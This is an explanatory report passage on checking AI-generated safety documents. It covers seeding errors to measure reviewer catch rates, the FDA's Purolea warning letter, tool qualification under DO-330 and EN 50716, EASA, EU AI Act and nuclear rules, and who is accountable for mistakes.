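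A review office that tracks only deadlines and signatures therefore shouldn't expect accountability to improve accuracy. It could instead pick a few approved answers each month and ask the reviewer to explain, with the standard open, why each is right and which exceptions they considered. An hour a month would be enough for five or six answers. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI-generated documents, and the students' task was much shorter than an engineer's review. Reviewers who fear blame may also query more correct answers, so the office should count how often that happens.

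### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports use software called threat image projection to measure whether screeners catch rare threats during normal work. It inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the software adds a false threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software had inserted a threat. If so, the screener inspects the image again without it, since the bag may also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

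The false threats also give screeners something to find, which should make them less likely to miss rare items. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the false threats. In Britain, the method is part of the regulated security programme for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of these false threats also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, about 79%, so the score from false threats overstated how well they detected real ones. Detection of false threats improved over the four years, but the study can't show whether screeners had become better at finding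 threats or had learned to recognise the stored images.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative set of the threats screeners have to find. For documents, the best source of planted errors is mistakes the tool has actually made, in its own wording.

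A company could plant errors in generated documents as follows:

1. A coordinator outside the review team copies a draft and plants errors in the copy. Some of them delete an exception or a hazard.
2. The coordinator records each change in a log that reviewers can't see.
3. The reviewer checks the copy as usual, knowing that the company sometimes plants errors but not when or how many.
4. The coordinator reveals the planted errors, counts how many the reviewer found, and transfers the reviewer's other corrections to the original draft.
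5. The reviewer checks the original wording of every changed passage.
6. Before release, software compares the final document with the log and blocks it if any planted change remains.

The planted errors stay out of the final record because the coordinator adds them only to a copy, which the document system should make impossible to sign or issue. The fifth step is easy to forget, but without it nobody would check the passages that the coordinator replaced. Airport screeners have to look at the bag again for the same reason. The number of planted errors should vary and sometimes be zero, or reviewers may stop looking once they have found the number they expect. The method isn't suitable for urgent work, such as a reply to a patient who may have a blood clot.

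Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 14/20 = 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. If the reviewer also found 7 real errors, the documents probably contained about 7/0.7 = 10, so about 3 remain. The number remaining would be about 8 at a 46% catch rate and about 1 at 88%. These estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, as in the airport data, more real errors remain than estimated.

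Twenty planted errors per reviewer are enough to reveal a very low catch rate, but too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If ten reviewers each check 20 and together find 140 of the 200, the confidence interval for the department's catch rate narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 false threats per screener to compare individuals roughly, and an average of 214 to reach the reliability they recommend when a score has consequences for the screener. Few engineers review enough documents for that, so a company should start by measuring the department. It should also count the correct passages that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would find every planted error.

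Airports, which are regulated, routinely do this with images. It is unclear whether any regulated organisation does it with AI-generated documents in its daily work. Stein recommends such tests for nuclear review but gives no example of a regulator that has introduced them.

### Working without the tool, and having time to check

Stein also recommends that reviewers periodically work without AI to keep the skills they need to notice its mistakes. The evidence that such skills can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that may become cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using it routinely to 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. The study also doesn't show whether occasional practice would prevent the decline, or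 how much practice would be enough.

For a safety team, some of this practice can also serve as a check. An engineer could analyse one system in ten without AI, while the tool drafts its own analysis of the same system. Comparing the two analyses would show what each had left out. The engineer would save no time on that system, but the company would learn more than from an exercise whose result nobody uses.

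EU airport rules also let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reports that people often get worse within 30 minutes at tasks that require constant attention to rare targets. One study found that airport screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. The 20-minute limit doesn't apply directly to engineers checking AI-generated answers, because they can pause or reread a clause, while screeners face a queue of bags.

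Slower participants in the greenhouse gas experiment were hardly more accurate, so more time doesn't guarantee better checking. But reviewers need time to open and read sources. A manager who expects them to open every cited clause should time a few full checks and set the deadline accordingly.

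## What do regulators require, and who answers for a mistake?

On 2 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to the owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that it had sold drugs without process validation, or showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner replied that she hadn't known this was legally required because the AI agent never told her.

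DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in these duties. The FDA cited an existing rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. If Purolea resumes production, it can still use AI for this work, but an authorised person in the quality unit has to review and clear anything the AI writes or recommends.

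Inspectors also saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company released drugs without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit didn't make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Quality Digest argues that the AI problems in the letter all resulted from these failures. That seems right, since a company that doesn't review its own batch records is unlikely to review an AI's drafts. The case therefore doesn't show how the FDA would treat a company whose reviewer checked a draft carefully and still missed an error. But the FDA says the review has to ensure that the documents are accurate and comply with the rules, so a reviewer's signature may not be enough if the document is wrong.

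A reviewer could have read every document the agent wrote and found nothing wrong, because the problem was a missing validation. To catch an omission like this, the reviewer has to start from the regulations and check where the company has met each requirement.

The FDA held the owner responsible, telling her that she answers for the quality of her drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract manufacturer. It didn't mention any responsibility of the AI's supplier.

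### Check the output or qualify the tool

Engineers relied on software tools long before language models. Safety standards let them either check a tool's output or qualify the tool, which means collecting formal evidence that it is good enough for its output to go unchecked.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants to apply this principle to AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

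The most detailed version of this principle in aviation is DO-330, a standard for the tools that engineers use to develop and test aircraft and air traffic control software. It doesn't cover a chatbot that helps write an operations manual, but it shows what qualification involves. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal guide by a group of the standard's users, explains when a company needs it:

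- If the company doesn't use the tool to show compliance with an objective of the software standard, it doesn't need to qualify the tool.
- If the tool could put an error into the software, the company can avoid qualification by verifying the output independently of the tool.
- If the tool could only fail to detect an error, the company can avoid qualification by independently verifying the output and confirming the activity that the tool replaced.
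- Otherwise, the company has to qualify the tool.

The third rule matters a lot for AI reviewers. If a language model reads a hazard analysis and reports no problems, its report contains nothing for an engineer to check. The engineer has to review the hazard analysis itself, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

When a company must qualify a tool, the effort depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the aircraft software is. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D covers software whose failure would have minor effects. The table shows the tool qualification levels (TQLs), most of which also appear in a guide by the tool vendor Rapita Systems.

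| What the tool could do wrong | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company also relies on the tool to cut other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) has 76 objectives, and TQL-5 has 14. A tool that turns diagrams into source code for level A software needs TQL-1 if nobody compares the code with the diagrams. Most tools need only TQL-5, which requires no evidence about the tool's development. An ordinary compiler usually needs no qualification, because engineers test the software it produces.

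### Rail's tool classes

Rail's software standard, EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023), has a similar system, which sorts tools into three classes. The evidence in the table applies to software with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest.

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output can't contribute to the running software, even indirectly | Text editor | The tool suits the job |
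| T2 | It helps to test or check, so it could miss a defect but can't create one in the running software | Static analysis tool, which looks for faults in code without running it | Also a justification that covers possible failures, a manual, and control of versions |
| T3 | Its output can contribute to the running software | Compiler | Also evidence that the output is correct or that someone will detect its failures |

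The company has to classify each use of a general language model separately, because an engineer could use the same model to tidy up a paragraph (T1), look for faults in a test plan (T2) and write code (T3).

Drafting requirements is the hardest use to classify. The definition of T1, the class that requires the least evidence, excludes tools that contribute to the software "directly or indirectly". An assistant that drafts requirements seems to contribute indirectly, because if it leaves one out, the programmers may never write the function that would have met it. A company could still put the assistant in T1, since the standard's examples of that class include a requirements tool that can't generate code, but that example probably refers to software that stores and links requirements written by people. A cautious company would fully check generated requirements, whatever class it assigns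 to the tool.

### Why a general language model is hard to qualify

Both systems work best for a tool with a narrow, exactly defined job. EN 50716 requires T2 and T3 tools to have a specification or manual that clearly defines their behaviour. Nobody can write a specification for a tool that answers questions about signalling rules precisely enough for a tester to predict each answer. For TQL-1, a company would also need evidence of how the developer built the tool, and the supplier of a commercial model is unlikely to provide enough detail.

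The black-box approach of TQL-5 looks more promising. A company could test whether a model flags every citation of a withdrawn clause, but simpler software can already do that with a fixed rule. People want a language model for open-ended work, such as noticing a missing hazard, which is much harder to turn into a testable requirement.

EN 50716 offers several kinds of evidence for T3 tools, and a language model has trouble with most of them:

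- **A history of successful use.** If reviewers miss errors, the record will make the model look more accurate than it is.
- **Validation by tests.** The company can test the model, but showing a very low error rate takes thousands of questions.
- **Comparison with a different tool.** Two language models may share blind spots, as in Litvak's test of AI reviewers.
- **Checking the output.** This is the same work that a company would do without qualification.

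Comparison works better if the second tool follows different principles. The standard's example is a program that checks balise positions against the rules, as CLEARSY's solver does with track data.

A company also has to justify each new version of a T2 or T3 tool, for example by identifying the changes and showing that they are unlikely to have introduced serious new faults. This is difficult with an online model because its users seldom know what the supplier changed. The supplier may also withdraw the old version.

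iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* contains part of a draft amendment from April 2026 that addresses these tools. It adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The draft points out that AI can be part of tools in any of the three classes, and that a table about AI in the architecture of railway software doesn't directly apply to support tools. For tools that depend on changing models or outside services, companies should record the versions of those too, and consider keeping local copies in case the supplier discontinues the tool. CENELEC's members had until 26 June to comment, and the page lists April 2027 as the publication date.

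A company can keep a local copy of a model only if the developer has released it for download. NIER Engineering ran its rail tool on its own machines, which would also let it keep using the same version. This setup rules out the strongest models, which are available only online.

Standards bodies and regulators are developing more specific rules. Slides by ELISA (2026), an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems, mention a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes a separate strand of EASA's work on trustworthy AI tools for 2024 to 2027.

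### How good does the check have to be?

Since they cannot qualify the tool, most companies will have to check its output. The principle is weakest here for generated text, because it allows a check in place of a reliable tool without specifying how many errors the check must find. Under EN 50716, a company that replaces manual work with a tool can justify the output by the same steps it used for the manual work. But if reviewers used to find errors in human drafts by noticing clumsy writing, those steps may find fewer errors in a generated draft.

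The standard includes a better approach in a note about compilers that nobody has shown to be trustworthy. A company can use such a compiler if it tests and analyses the compiled code and has shown that these checks can detect the kinds of errors a faulty compiler might cause. Applying this approach to generated documents would mean showing that reviewers can find errors such as a missing exception or an outdated interval. A practical way to test this is to plant such errors in documents before review. The note is only an example about compilers, so a company that didn't test its reviewers this way wouldn't be breaking the standard.

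### Independent assessment in rail

EN 50716 separates the people who build safety software from those who check it, for two reasons. People in different roles should be less likely to share a misconception, and those who judge safety shouldn't be under pressure from colleagues, supervisors or commercial interests.

The software's designer can't also be its verifier, who checks each stage, or its validator, who decides whether it is fit for its intended use. Nobody may release the software for operation without the validator's authorisation. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator can't report to the project manager.

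From SIL 1 upwards, the project also needs an assessor, who may work for the supplier or the customer but must be organisationally independent of everyone else on the project. The assessor's job includes checking whether the staff are competent, they applied suitable methods properly, and the software is fit for its purpose. The assessor has access to all the project's documents and can watch tests or request more tests.

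AI could weaken this arrangement without anybody noticing. Before, one engineer wrote a document and another checked it. If a model now writes the document and an engineer corrects it, the company may be tempted to count that engineer as the independent verifier, and then only one person has thought about the contents. EN 50716 doesn't seem to allow this. It assigns each role to a person, group or organisation, so a model can't be the designer. The engineer who asked for the draft and corrected it is its author, and somebody else still has to verify it.

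The standard's rules about who reports to whom also can't stop the designer, verifier and assessor from asking the same model and getting the same wrong answer, so an assessor should find out which tools the project used.

### Europe's plans for AI in aviation

EASA sorts AI into four levels by the role of the human user.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision |
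| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

An assistant that answers an engineer's questions fits the Level 1 description. The level alone doesn't determine how much checking an answer needs, because a Level 1 assistant could help with anything from writing a newsletter to calculating a fuel reserve. For tools used inside a company, EASA's principle of verifying or qualifying is more useful.

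EASA also says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the planned human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For a document assistant, a realistic answer would include how long a check takes and how many documents each reviewer gets.

EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025 as the proposal NPA 2025-07, are not yet binding. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

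In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. EASA's conference paper lists language models among the emerging technologies to be discussed at a September event, so detailed aviation rules for them are unlikely soon.

### The EU AI Act

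Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

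Awareness is a modest goal, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for AI systems that give safety advice.

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

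Even then, most assistants that answer questions about safety rules probably won't count as high-risk. The Act's list of stand-alone uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some critical infrastructure. A tool that tells an engineer which clause applies is neither on the list nor a component of the train. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients is more likely to qualify, because it can be a medical device. Whether it does depends partly on the provider's stated purpose, so a hospital shouldn't assume a general chatbot has gone through the checks a medical device needs.

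The Act applies to aircraft and trains mainly through each sector's own rules. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The details are still changing. The July amendment also modified the EU's basic aviation regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have mostly published principles for AI and left the binding requirements to older rules. In a 2024 joint paper on AI in nuclear applications, the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States based the care a system needs on how autonomous it is and what the consequences would be if it failed. The US regulator, the NRC, had published a scale of autonomy in its 2023 plan for AI. A drafting assistant would be at the first level, where a machine assists human decisions.

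The older US rules already cover much of what could go wrong with a generated document. They require companies to have designs verified by people who didn't do the original work. They also require the information that companies give the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects, so a company is responsible for a hazard that a model left out as well as for a wrong leak rate.

The US nuclear industry's quality standard, NQA-1, gives companies the same choice as the aviation and rail standards. A company that uses a computer program for a design analysis must either verify the program in advance or verify its results each time. Verifying the results each time is the realistic option for a language model.

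### Regulators use these tools too

In June 2025, the FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa to help its staff read, write and summarise. The following month, CNN reported that current and former employees said Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented research. The FDA, like the companies it inspects, therefore needs someone to check what its AI writes.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. An engineer can check an AI's answer about an existing regulation against the text, but that check won't reveal a mistake in the regulation itself. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule for public comment, which gives outside experts a chance to find errors. But commenters read a finished draft, and they may overlook a missing exception for the same reasons as any other reviewer.

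If a company and its regulator use similar models, the regulator's approval may add much less assurance than it seems to. EASA advises aviation authorities to find out where AI is already in use, including in their own processes. That would be a good time to also ask which models applicants use.

### Does it help to name a responsible person?

Requiring a named person to clear each document appeals to regulators because it settles who answers for a mistake. Critics object that it doesn't help the person find the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the blame falls on a nearby human who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that people are mostly unable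 to do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies may therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to use.

The experiments with reviewers support part of this objection, since people who don't look at the evidence miss errors however much is at stake for them. Workload can also make proper checking impossible. If an authorised person has to clear 30 generated documents a week and a proper check takes three hours per document, checking them all would take 90 hours. Whoever set this workload has decided that most of the documents will go out without a proper check, but the reviewer is the one who signs them.

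Responsibility does change what people do. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias. A reviewer who will have to defend a document has a reason to open the sources and to refuse a deadline that is too short. The refusal has more effect if the reviewer can block the release, as the rail validator can with software. Responsibility also gives a company a reason to pay for checking, which may matter more than its effect on any one reviewer.

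A responsible and competent person would probably have helped in the Purolea case. Process validation is a basic requirement, and somebody who knew the drug rules would have asked about it without any help from AI. Asking would have taken much less skill than finding an outdated number in a 300-page analysis.

A reviewer who expects punishment for every missed error has a reason to hide the ones that surface later, so the company learns less about how well its checks work. EU aviation law tries to limit this problem by protecting people who report safety incidents, except in serious cases such as gross negligence. A company could treat errors in AI-generated documents the same way, punishing a reviewer who signed without looking but not one who did the full check and missed something.

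On balance, the critics are right that a signature alone doesn't help reviewers catch more errors, but that is a better reason to add requirements than to stop naming a responsible person. Managers who decide how much time a check gets should also be held responsible. The FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner, which puts pressure on the person who can hire a competent reviewer or stop production.

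Regulators could also ask for evidence that the checks work, as the EU does for airport screeners. The FDA's rule on quality units, DO-330 and EN 50716 contain no similar requirement for the people who check generated documents. A regulator could start by asking companies what share of seeded errors their reviewers find.
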